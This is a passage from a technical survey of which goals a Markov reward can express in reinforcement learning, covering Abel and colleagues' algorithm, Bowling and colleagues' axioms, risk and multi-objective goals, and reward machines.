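A post by Abel and colleagues gives a more visual example, in which a robot must go all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. If a Markov reward made both directions optimal, a step either way would be optimal in every cell of the circuit, because each policy passes through every cell. A robot that steps clockwise in a corner and anticlockwise in the next cell would then also be optimal, even though it would move back and forth between those two cells forever and never complete the circuit.

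For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on an open grid. If Bob may start in any cell, a reward that makes always going left and always going up both optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some cells and up in others. More generally, if two good policies differ in k states and Bob passes through all of those states under either policy, any Markov reward that makes both policies optimal also makes all 2ᵏ − 2 mixtures of them optimal. Two shifts give two mixtures, cleaning twice and restocking twice, while ten states give 1,022.

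Some tasks have no Markov reward only because they distinguish between policies that produce the same behavior. Suppose Bob starts in the left of two rooms and stays there forever if he takes action 2. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left room and action 1 in the right room. No reward can rank this policy above one that takes action 2 in both rooms, because Bob never enters the right room under either policy and collects the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by defining goals over histories, so that two policies that produce the same histories are equally good. That seems reasonable, since Alice's preference concerns what Bob would do in a room he never enters. The shift task can't be excluded this way, because its four policies produce different histories.

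### Finding a reward by linear programming

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. For each policy π, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that Bob takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) × R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. For "clean, restock", ρ is 5.26 for cleaning in the morning, 4.74 for restocking in the evening, and 0 for everything else. Because the value is linear in the unknown rewards, each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming is a standard technique for finding the best solution to such a system. For a set of acceptable policies under the equal criterion, the algorithm has four steps:

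1. List the fringe, meaning every bad policy that differs from some good policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute ρ for every good policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all good policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return these rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward realises the task.

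In the shift example, the fringe consists of cleaning twice and restocking twice. Each must fall short of the good policies by ε, so their total must fall short by 2ε. But the totals are equal, so ε can't be positive.

The algorithm only has to compare the good policies with the fringe, not with every bad policy. From any policy that isn't optimal, Bob can reach an optimal one by changing his action in one state at a time, without ever lowering his value. Suppose every good policy has a higher value than every fringe policy. Then the optimal policy must be good, because otherwise Bob could go from a good policy to a fringe policy without lowering his value. When he starts from a bad policy, his changes must therefore take him through a fringe policy before he reaches a good one. That fringe policy's value is at least as high as the bad policy's, so every good policy has a higher value than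 the bad one.

In a problem with ten states and four actions, each of the million or so policies has only 30 neighbours that differ in one state. (The paper's appendix bounds the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of good policies. This leaves out the number of states, though the fringe remains small enough for the argument.)

The same reasoning gives a quick test for either criterion. If a Markov reward places all the good policies above all the bad ones, it must be possible to turn any good policy into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, passing only through good policies. "Clean, restock" can't be turned into "restock, clean" this way. The same is true of always going left and always going up, because changing the action in just one cell produces an unacceptable policy.

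Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, turns the range criterion into a precise geometric condition. If each policy's ρ is treated as a point in space, a suitable reward exists exactly when some flat surface separates the good points from the bad ones. This is possible only if no weighted average of good points equals a weighted average of bad points. In the shift task, the two good policies have the same midpoint as the two bad ones, so no suitable reward exists.

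Miura also shows that two reward signals, each with a threshold, can express the task. Restocking gives 1 on the first signal and −1 on the second. With γ at 0.9, the first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, so the discounted amount of restocking must lie between 2 and 8. It is 4.74 and 5.26 for the two good policies, and 0 and 10 for the bad ones. Enough signals and thresholds can express any acceptable set of deterministic policies, provided Alice doesn't distinguish between policies with the same ρ. But Bob then has to satisfy several constraints at once instead of maximising one number.

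### Rewards with few values, and several environments

The linear program runs in polynomial time, so the time it takes grows manageably with the size of the problem, but it must be free to use any number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1. A fast method that works in every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

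The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "u or v or w", is true. In the environment, Bob takes one action and lands at random in one of several end states, whose rewards, each 0 or 1, represent truth values. One action leads to "u" or "not u" with equal probability, and Alice requires its value to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so exactly one of the two states must have reward 1. Another action leads to u, v or w with equal probability, and Alice requires its value to be above 0, so at least one of the three must have reward 1. Finding the rewards therefore means solving the puzzle. If fractional rewards were allowed, Alice could assign 0.5 to all of these end states and meet the requirements without solving the puzzle.

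Alice may also want a single reward that works in several environments. She can combine the constraints from all of them into one linear program, which again returns a reward or shows that none exists. Abel and colleagues show that there may be no single reward even when the task has a reward in each environment separately. In their example, Bob starts in room A or room B with equal probability, and Alice wants him to press button 1 in A and button 2 in B. In one building, button 1 keeps him where he is and button 2 moves him to the other room. Alice's policy then takes him to A and keeps him there, so a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B realises the task. In another building the buttons have the opposite effects, so the same policy takes him to B and keeps him there, and Alice needs the opposite rewards.

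This proof covers only rewards that depend on the room. If Alice can also reward actions, she can give 1 for pressing the right button in each room, and the same reward works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are other examples where these rewards would fail too. Skalse and Abate prove something similar for instructions about what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, Alice can list the states that have no way back and penalise Bob for entering them. But the list changes with the environment, so no single reward works in all of them. Drawing up the list also takes the detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

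### How often random tasks fail

The four policies in the shift example form 15 non-empty sets. Nine have a reward under the equal criterion: the four single policies, the four pairs that differ in only one shift, and the set of all four policies. The range criterion adds the four sets of three, for a total of 13. The two sets with no reward under either criterion are Alice's original task and its opposite, in which Bob must do the same job twice.

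In larger environments, Abel and colleagues estimated the share by sampling. Their standard environment has four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm under both criteria. Each set held two policies, except when they were varying set size. They varied one feature at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and the spread of the set (how much the acceptable policies differ from one another).

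In nearly every setting, some of the 200 tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks were expressible under the range criterion than under the equal criterion. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets of policies grew larger and, most strikingly, as the policies became more spread out. The effect of spread makes sense because policies that differ in more states have more mixtures. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

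The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't measure how often designers should expect them, because people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random. Many ordinary tasks require one particular result and leave other choices open in each state separately. A Markov reward can express these tasks, because any mixture of acceptable policies is also acceptable.

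The second experiment tests whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm designed. It uses the four-by-three grid world from the first section, which has a wall, a goal and a fire. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or the fire. An action works as intended 65% of the time. Otherwise, the agent slips at right angles to the intended direction and is equally likely to go to either side.

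Abel and colleagues chose two acceptable policies that are extremely cautious near the fire. In cells next to it, both policies take a safe sideways action and rely on a slip to make progress. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps and chose a random action 20% of the time. Abel and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

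With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two cautious policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy levelled off slightly short of a perfect match. The score favours the designed reward because it measures resemblance to the two policies from which Abel and colleagues built that reward. They note that neither reward is necessarily better, and they attribute the fast learning to the amount of knowledge contained in the acceptable set. The experiment confirms that the construction works, but it isn't evidence that such rewards help when Alice doesn't already know what Bob should do.

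### What the proofs assume

Abel and colleagues list six assumptions:

- Rewards are Markov and deterministic.
- Policies are deterministic.
- The environment is finite.
- The discount factor belongs to the environment.
- The effect of reward on the learning process doesn't count.
- The value or return from the starting state decides whether a reward realises a task.

Some of these matter little to the negative result. The shift task still has no Markov reward if Alice chooses the discount factor herself, or if she requires the good policies to do better than the others from every state instead of only the first. Allowing randomised policies doesn't help either, and it adds new failures, because the value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones. If Alice wants Bob to choose his job by tossing a coin, so that nobody can predict it, no Markov reward makes the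 coin toss better than every fixed schedule.

A finite environment matters more for the algorithm, whose running time depends on the length of Alice's specification. A complete ordering has an entry for every policy, so the method suits small examples but would be infeasible for Go.

The restriction to Markov rewards matters most. If the state also recorded which job Bob did last, Alice could reward him for switching. A later section describes more systematic ways to add memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the paper by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, suggests using the algorithm to detect when the state contains too little information for the task. This is probably the most useful way for a designer to read a negative result, since it points to something she can change.

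The theorem shows that some combinations of environment and task have no Markov reward. Abel and Ho informally restate it as saying that every finite environment has such a task. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, Alice can realise any acceptable set by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as policies. They argue that if the goal already specifies the behaviour, the agent has little left to compute beyond carrying out the policy or expressing it in another form, and that intelligence as McCarthy defined it should involve more. They prefer to define goals as preferences over histories, without reference to any particular environment, so that the agent has to work out how to bring about the histories it prefers.

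The grid world experiment illustrates their point, since Alice had to supply two complete policies before Bob started learning. The objection applies less to orderings of trajectories, because in a random environment Bob can't tell from a ranking of outcomes which actions will produce them. The objection also barely weakens the counterexample. Alice can ask for each job to be done once a day without listing any policies, and Bob may have to discover how the shifts work. A Markov reward based only on the current shift and job still can't express her request.

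## The conditions a goal must meet to be a reward

Bowling and colleagues state goals as preferences over histories instead of policies. Since actions can go wrong, Alice also has to compare gambles, such as a 90% chance of coffee and a 10% chance of a spill against a guaranteed cup of tea. They therefore formally define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions over whole histories. They then work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent.

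Bob's policy and his environment determine how likely each history of n steps is. Alice prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, she always prefers the distribution over histories it produces. Suppose one policy has a total reward of n after n steps, while another spends time charging at the start and has 2n − 100. The second has the higher total from step 101 onwards, so Alice prefers it. This definition works for tasks that end and for tasks that go on forever, but it leaves two policies unranked if they keep overtaking each other.

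### Four axioms and a utility function

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when preferences over gambles reduce to a single number. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, Alice prefers one or is indifferent. She may answer that coffee and tea are equally good, but she can't decline to compare them.
- Transitivity: if she likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, she likes coffee at least as much as water.
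- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. If she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to a coin toss between tea and water.
- Continuity: if she ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, some gamble between coffee and water is exactly as good to her as tea.

A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, such that Alice always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates how to build one by assigning a utility of 1 to the best outcome, coffee, and 0 to the worst, water. If Alice is indifferent between tea and a 70% chance of coffee (with water otherwise), tea has a utility of 0.7. Only the zero point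 and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

These four axioms already guarantee a history-based reward. When step t follows history h, pay Bob the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When Bob adds up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, so his total is the utility of the final history minus the utility of the empty history. In the coffee task, let u be 1 for a history with exactly one delivery and 0 for any other. The first cup then earns 1, the second −1, and later cups 0, since the task has already failed. Bowling and colleagues therefore regard the reward hypothesis as trivially true if rewards may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward requires one more condition.

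### The fifth axiom

A preference relation can express how much better one thing is than another, even though it contains no numbers. Suppose Alice prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D. Then her utility function u satisfies u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides gives the expected utilities of two gambles, so Alice is indifferent between a fair coin toss between A and D and one between B and C.

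Now let t be a single step, meaning one observation and the action Bob takes after it, and write t·A for the step t followed by A. A Markov reward adds the same amount r(t) to t·A and t·B. It therefore cancels when we compare them, and only the discounting of what follows remains:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here the discount factor γ(t) may differ from step to step. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns this into a statement about gambles. Alice must be indifferent between

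- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

Bowling and colleagues call this condition temporal γ-indifference. It must hold for every step t and all A and B, with each γ(t) between 0 and 1. When γ(t) is 1, each of the two gambles is a fair coin toss between A and B, with t coming before one of them. Alice must not care which one t delays, even if she likes A far more than B.

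Their main theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function with u = 0 for the empty history and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To derive the equation from the axioms, let B be the empty history and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The indifference then becomes u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Proving the converse takes a few lines of algebra.

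Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the reward and the discount factor from Alice's preferences. For each step, it compares taking the step once with taking it twice in a row. The theorem gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so γ(t) equals u(t·t)/u(t) − 1 whenever u(t) isn't 0. The running time grows slightly faster than the number of observation and action pairs. The algorithm assumes that Alice's preferences satisfy the axioms.

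### The coffee task fails the fifth axiom

Let t be the delivery of a cup. Adding it to the empty history raises the utility from 0 to 1, so r(t) = 1. Adding it to a history that already has a coffee lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so

0 = 1 + γ(t) × 1

and γ(t) would have to be −1. The axiom allows only values from 0 to 1, so the one-coffee task has no Markov reward. The exact utilities don't matter, because γ(t) comes out negative whenever Alice prefers one cup both to none and to two. Allowing negative discount factors wouldn't help either. With γ(t) at −1, three cups would have a utility of 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, as good as one cup.

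The goal has a utility function, so it satisfies the first four axioms and fails only the fifth. The proof assumes that the first and second deliveries are the same step, with the same observation and action. The shift task from the previous section fails in a similar way, because what Alice wants in the evening depends on what Bob did in the morning.

### Earlier axioms and the discount factor

Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier papers. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether rational preferences must have a fixed discount factor. He added three axioms to a version of the usual four. The most important is dynamic consistency, which requires that Alice's preferences between plans for what Bob does after an action stay the same once he has taken it. Together, the axioms imply a reward and a discount factor for each state and action.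 The discount factor can exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

Earlier economists derived an upper limit of 1. They assumed that every sequence of steps has a bounded utility, including one that repeats the same step forever. Pitis replies that some such sequences can't happen. In chess, for example, White can't repeat a pawn move, so there is no reason to require a utility for a sequence that repeats one forever.

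Pitis illustrates the problem with a fixed discount factor using an agent that walks forever along a cliff. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down to a lower one but can't climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and routes that change paths have their own utilities. These utilities don't seem irrational. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that match the best plans value the high path at −30 and the middle path at −20, so the middle path ranks above the high one. He proves that no fixed discount factor below 1 avoids this reversal.

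A fixed discount factor can still give the correct optimal policy. For any discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function makes the best achievable values equal the true utilities. Any errors affect only suboptimal policies, so they matter only if Bob's policy is not optimal.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced Pitis's extra axioms with one, memorylessness. If two futures start from the same state, Alice's preference between them must not depend on how Bob got there. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. To get a plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, they need a stronger axiom called additivity. Under additivity, Bob can optimise each undecided part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already fixed.

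They also consider goals for which only the end result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not figure skating. For such a goal, the utility of a trajectory is the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first, much like the progress bonuses in the opening section. The coffee task would be a goal of this kind if the state recorded how many cups Bob had delivered.

Temporal γ-indifference covers both memorylessness and additivity. With γ(t) fixed at 1 it is equivalent to additivity, and with any positive γ(t) it is equivalent to memorylessness. (Bowling and colleagues also include 0 in the second equivalence, but a multiplier of 0 makes Alice indifferent to everything after the step, which memorylessness doesn't allow.)

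### When Alice and Bob see different things

So far, the reward has depended only on what Bob, the agent, observes. Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer with her own observations, which may include things Bob can't see. Her goal is then a preference over her own histories, and the theorem applies to her steps instead of his.

As in the opening section, adding a record of earlier deliveries fixes the coffee task. It works here because the record makes the first and second cups different steps for Alice. A memory with three states is enough: no cups, one cup, or more than one.

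In this version, Alice discounts the rewards before she sends them, and Bob adds them up. If the discount factor is below 1, the same delivery brings him a smaller reward the later it comes, so the reward need not be Markov from his point of view. Bowling and colleagues mention that she could send the reward and the discount factor separately. Either way, the theorem guarantees that the totals match Alice's preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that Bob can act on them.

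### Values that Alice won't compare

Completeness fails if Alice thinks some outcomes can't be compared. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues give the examples of happiness and justice, and of a walk on the beach and breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

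Incomparability differs from indifference. If Alice were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, making the breakfast slightly better would lead her to prefer it, but it may not if she finds them incomparable. A reward can't represent incomparability, because for any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal.

Alice can still choose a reward that agrees with every comparison she is willing to make and fills in the rest. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that there is usually more than one way to complete a goal like this. Bob has to act anyway, so he needs some way to choose. But the reward then contains judgements that Alice never made, and Bob can't tell them from the ones she did.

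### Attitudes to risk

Independence had sceptics from the start. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate it. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. The two options share an 89% chance of $1 million in the first case and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore the shared part, which leaves the same choice in both cases, so no utility function can account for both answers.

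Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by arguing that people's goals differ from how they behave in pursuing them. Someone who changes her mind when she sees that two of her choices conflict may just have made a mistake. The argument is less convincing for someone who understands the conflict and stands by both choices.

An ordinary dislike of risk is compatible with the independence axiom, so Abel and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the Allais paradox that the axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals. In an example from Skalse and Abate, Alice might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. She would have this preference if her utility were the square root of the return, because the certain 5 would then have a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of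 about 1.66. Since this goal has a utility function, it satisfies all four axioms.

The goal here violates the fifth axiom. Suppose each delivery earns 1 and there is no discounting. The utilities of one, two and three deliveries are 1, 1.41 and 1.73. To match the first two, the reward would have to be 1 and the discount factor 0.41, but three deliveries would then have a utility of about 1.59 instead of 1.73. Each delivery is worth less the more Bob has already made, so the reward must depend on a running total. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no Markov reward can express an increasing transformation of the return unless the transformation only changes the return's scale and zero point.

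Their framework has a constant discount factor, and the result has exceptions if the discount factor can vary by step. Take u = 1 − e^(−G), another standard utility for people who dislike risk, where G is the undiscounted return. The theorem's formula gives these utilities if each delivery has a reward of about 0.63 and a discount factor of about 0.37, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. A Markov reward in Bowling and colleagues' sense can therefore express this attitude to risk.

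Some risk-sensitive goals break independence. Suppose Alice scores a policy by its average return minus three times the variance. A guaranteed return of 2 scores 2 and a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0, so she prefers the 2. But a coin toss between them has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2, and she prefers a guaranteed 0 to the coin toss.

Bowling and colleagues use this kind of goal in an example where Bob receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If he always chooses 1, his total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. If he chooses the opposite of the first reward, his total is always 1 and so is his score. Bob has to remember the first reward to follow this better policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. A Markov reward can then make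 the better policy optimal, but the goal still violates independence, so no reward can reproduce all of Alice's scores.

Abel and Ho cite Ávila Pires and co-authors (2025), who add a "stock" to the agent's decision-making so that it can pursue goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

### Strict priorities and constraints

Suppose Alice wants coffee, but avoiding burns to her colleagues takes absolute priority. She prefers coffee without a burn to no coffee, and no coffee to a burn. Continuity requires some gamble between coffee without a burn and a burn to be exactly as good to her as no coffee. But the gamble is worse than no coffee if it carries any chance of a burn, and better if it carries none. Since no gamble is equally good, no utility function can represent her preferences.

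In a lexicographic ranking of two objectives, the second matters only when options tie on the first, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express such a ranking, except in trivial cases, such as when the two objectives always agree or always conflict.

A heavy penalty can come close, though. Suppose that any two of Bob's deterministic policies with different risks differ by at least 0.001 expected burns, and that no two differ by more than 10 in the value of their coffee. Any penalty above 10,000 per burn then ranks these policies exactly as Alice does. Skalse and Abate also allow randomised policies, whose risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite penalty is enough. Few people are likely to have strict priorities anyway, since Alice's would require her to give up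 coffee forever to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of a burn.

Another option is to drop continuity. Melvin Hausner did so in 1953 and obtained utilities with several components instead of one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava et al., 2025) brings this approach to reinforcement learning through an axiomatic framework for Markov decision processes with lexicographic objectives.

A constraint on averages violates independence as well as continuity. Suppose Alice wants as much coffee as possible with no more than one spill per day on average. Plan A delivers two coffees and causes one spill a day. Plan B delivers five coffees and causes two spills a day, which exceeds her limit, so she prefers A. Now suppose the office closes on half of all days, with no coffee and no spills. Plan A then averages one coffee and half a spill a day, while plan B averages 2.5 coffees and one spill. Both meet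 the limit, so she prefers B.

Continuity fails, for example, when the first plan gives five coffees and one spill, the second gives two coffees and no spills, and the third breaks the limit of one spill on average. Mixing even a tiny chance of the third plan into the first pushes the average above one spill, so no mixture of the two is as good as the second plan.

Bowling and colleagues have another objection to such constraints. In the morning, before Bob knows whether the office will open, plan B is the best plan for an open office. Once he learns that it is open, plan B is certain to cause two spills, and he should switch to plan A. His behaviour on an open day therefore depends on a closed day that never happened. Bowling and colleagues consider this much harder to defend than a violation of independence alone. Still, a company with an annual safety limit may want its robots to treat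 the year's risk as a budget, and a constraint would then state its goal correctly where a single reward would not.

### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate's theorem about multiple objectives covers all these cases. Suppose Alice has k reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their values under each. If a single Markov reward can reproduce her ranking, then so can a weighted sum of the k rewards. No single Markov reward can therefore reproduce a rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, such rules include strict priorities and constraints, as well as maximising the lowest of several values and counting how many targets a policy meets.

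They compare the result to a theorem about social choice that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group's preferences and those of its members all have utility functions, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives have different discount factors, as Pitis shows in a later paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). Suppose Alice values a coffee at 1.5 and discounts by 0.5 per step, while her colleague values a watered plant at 1 and discounts by 0.9. Bob maximises the sum of their discounted values but can do only one job. If he can do it now, he should fetch the coffee. If he has to wait one step, the coffee is worth 0.75 and the plant 0.9, so he should plan to water the plant.

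After the step has passed, Bob must stick to this plan or he will contradict his earlier preference. But the situation now looks just like the first one, where coffee was better. To be consistent, he has to know how much time has passed, so the reward can't be Markov. The sum of the two utilities is also a utility, so the first four axioms hold and only the fifth fails.

Skalse and Abate call instructions about what must be possible "modal tasks". These fail an even earlier condition, that the goal be a preference over histories. Suppose Alice wants Bob to always be able to return to the start. Bob could have the same history in two buildings, only one of which has a way back. Alice would approve of what happened in that building but not in the other, so her goal isn't a preference over histories.

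Researchers have proposed many other ways to specify objectives. Subramani et al. compare the expressive power of 17 of them in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They point out that many methods for learning rewards from people assume a Markov objective. If no Markov reward captures the person's real goal, such a method can at best approximate it.

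### Whether reward should be a vector

Silver and colleagues claim in "Reward is enough" that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They see methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue instead for a vector reward, with one component for each objective, in "Scalar reward is not enough". A self-driving car, for example, might have separate rewards for short journeys, low energy use and avoiding harm.

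Their main mathematical argument is that a weighted sum can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose Bob has three policies. Each day, the first scores 10 for coffee and 0 for tidiness, the second scores 0 for coffee and 10 for tidiness, and the third scores 4 for both. Alice wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible, so she chooses the third policy. But for any weights that add up to 1, the third policy's weighted sum is 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5.

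Whether this rules out a scalar reward depends on whether Alice compares the two scores each day or compares their long-run averages. If she judges each day by its lower score, her goal has a utility for each history, and the change in utility gives Bob a scalar reward that depends on history. Extra coffee then adds no reward until tidiness catches up. If she judges by the lower of the two long-run averages, Bob can do better by tossing a coin each morning to choose between the extremes, which averages 5 on both scores. Alice is indifferent between the extremes but prefers a mixture of them, which violates independence, so no scalar reward can express her goal, even one that depends on history.

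Silver and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for any goal that satisfies the four axioms, provided that the reward may depend on history. Vamplew and colleagues are right that Markov rewards express much less, and that no scalar reward can express goals such as strict priorities.

Vamplew and colleagues also consider vector rewards more general, since a scalar is a vector with one component. But Bob also needs a rule for combining the components to decide, for example, whether 10 and 0 is better than 4 and 4. If that rule gives each history a number and he maximises the average of that number, the goal has a scalar reward again.

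The case for using several reward signals instead of one is stronger when goals change. Suppose one policy delivers ten coffees with four spills, and another delivers six with one. If each coffee adds a point and each spill subtracts one, the totals are 6 and 5, so the first policy is better. If Alice later doubles the penalty for a spill, the totals become 2 and 4, and the second is better. An agent that has learned to predict coffees and spills separately can switch at once, while an agent that has learned only the totals has to learn them again. An agent with a scalar reward could also switch at once if it could observe the spills and predicted them separately, so the advantage comes from what the agent learns rather than from what the reward can express.

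The evidence from biology also concerns the learner. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and that several signals regulate salt intake alone. They argue that dopamine isn't a universal reward signal, because it responds to unexpected rewards rather than to reward itself. This is good evidence that brains learn from many signals. They also note that food is worth more to a hungry animal, but this is weaker evidence against a scalar reward, which can depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state.

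Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might develop several internal rewards from a single external one, as organisms did through selection for reproduction, but they think it is more practical for engineers to build in the separate objectives from the start.

Their last argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They think a designer is more likely to specify several objectives correctly than to fit everything that matters into one number. Separate objectives also make decisions easier to explain and correct. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system with separate estimates for animal safety, human safety and production could detect that it has never faced this trade-off, and shut down or ask a person.

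A vector reward doesn't solve misspecification, because a designer can still leave out an objective or measure it badly. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system. They called scalar rewards undesirable for developing artificial general intelligence in their 2021 abstract, but changed this to insufficient for developing a human-aligned form of it in the 2022 journal version's abstract.

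## Adding memory: automata, temporal logic and reward programs

A Markov reward can express the one-coffee task if the state records whether Bob has delivered no cups, one cup or more than one. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that keeps such a record and gives rewards based on it. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and co-authors introduced reward machines in 2018.

### A reward machine for one coffee

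The machine has three states and changes state only when Bob delivers a cup:

| Cups delivered so far | Reward for a delivery | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | One |
| One | −1 | More than one |
| More than one | 0 | More than one |

At all other steps, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. Bob's full state now consists of his position, his load and the state of the machine. If there were 100 combinations of position and load, there are now 300 states, and standard learning algorithms work on them as before.

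Without discounting, Bob's total is 1 if he delivers exactly one cup and 0 otherwise, which is what Alice wants. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering two cups can score higher than delivering one. One coffee at step 10 earns 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. One coffee at step 0 and a second at step 50 earn 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.99, because the penalty comes so late that discounting nearly eliminates it.

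This doesn't matter if Bob can deliver one cup immediately and then stop, because that earns 1 and is still his best policy. But suppose the coffee machine has an express button that puts one cup on the desk immediately and sends a second cup fifty steps later. If the ordinary route takes ten steps, Bob will press the button.

Alice can set the discount factor to 1, but then Bob has no reason to hurry. She can reward him only at closing time, when discounting scales every outcome equally, but then he gets no feedback during the day. Or she can increase the penalty with the delay. Cancelling a reward from fifty steps earlier takes a penalty of 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194, and the machine would need more than three states to record how long ago the first cup arrived.

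*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition of a reward machine, which has a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set of final states, a set of labels Σ, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. When the machine is in state u and receives the label σ, it moves to state δᵤ(u, σ) and gives the reward δᵣ(u, σ). A labelling function L(s, a, s′) turns each step in the environment into a label, such as "delivery" or "nothing relevant". The agent's policy depends on both the environment state s and the machine state u.

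An agent that knows the machine can also learn faster. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe a version of Q-learning that uses each step of experience once for every state of the machine. For each u, the agent looks up the reward r and the next machine state u′ that the step would have produced, and moves its estimate for action a in (s, u) towards

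r + γ × max Q(s′, u′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. One delivery therefore teaches Bob three things: a first cup earns 1, a second costs 1, and a third makes no difference. He can learn that a second cup is a mistake without ever delivering one.

### From finite automata to programs

A finite automaton can count up to any limit fixed in advance, but not beyond it. It can also enforce an order of events. In an example from Corazza and colleagues, an agent has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market, all without stepping into a trap. More powerful kinds of memory allow further tasks:

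| Memory | What it can record | A task it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | One of a fixed number of situations | Deliver exactly one coffee |
| One counter | A number with no upper limit | Deliver as many coffees as people ordered |
| One stack | A list, read from the latest entry | Find a treasure and retrace the route |
| Two or more counters | Anything a computer can store | Watch a route of any length, then repeat it in the same order |
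| Monitoring language | Values taken from events | Read the length of a trip and return exactly that far |
| Reward program | Whatever its author chooses | Beat the average delivery time of all previous days |

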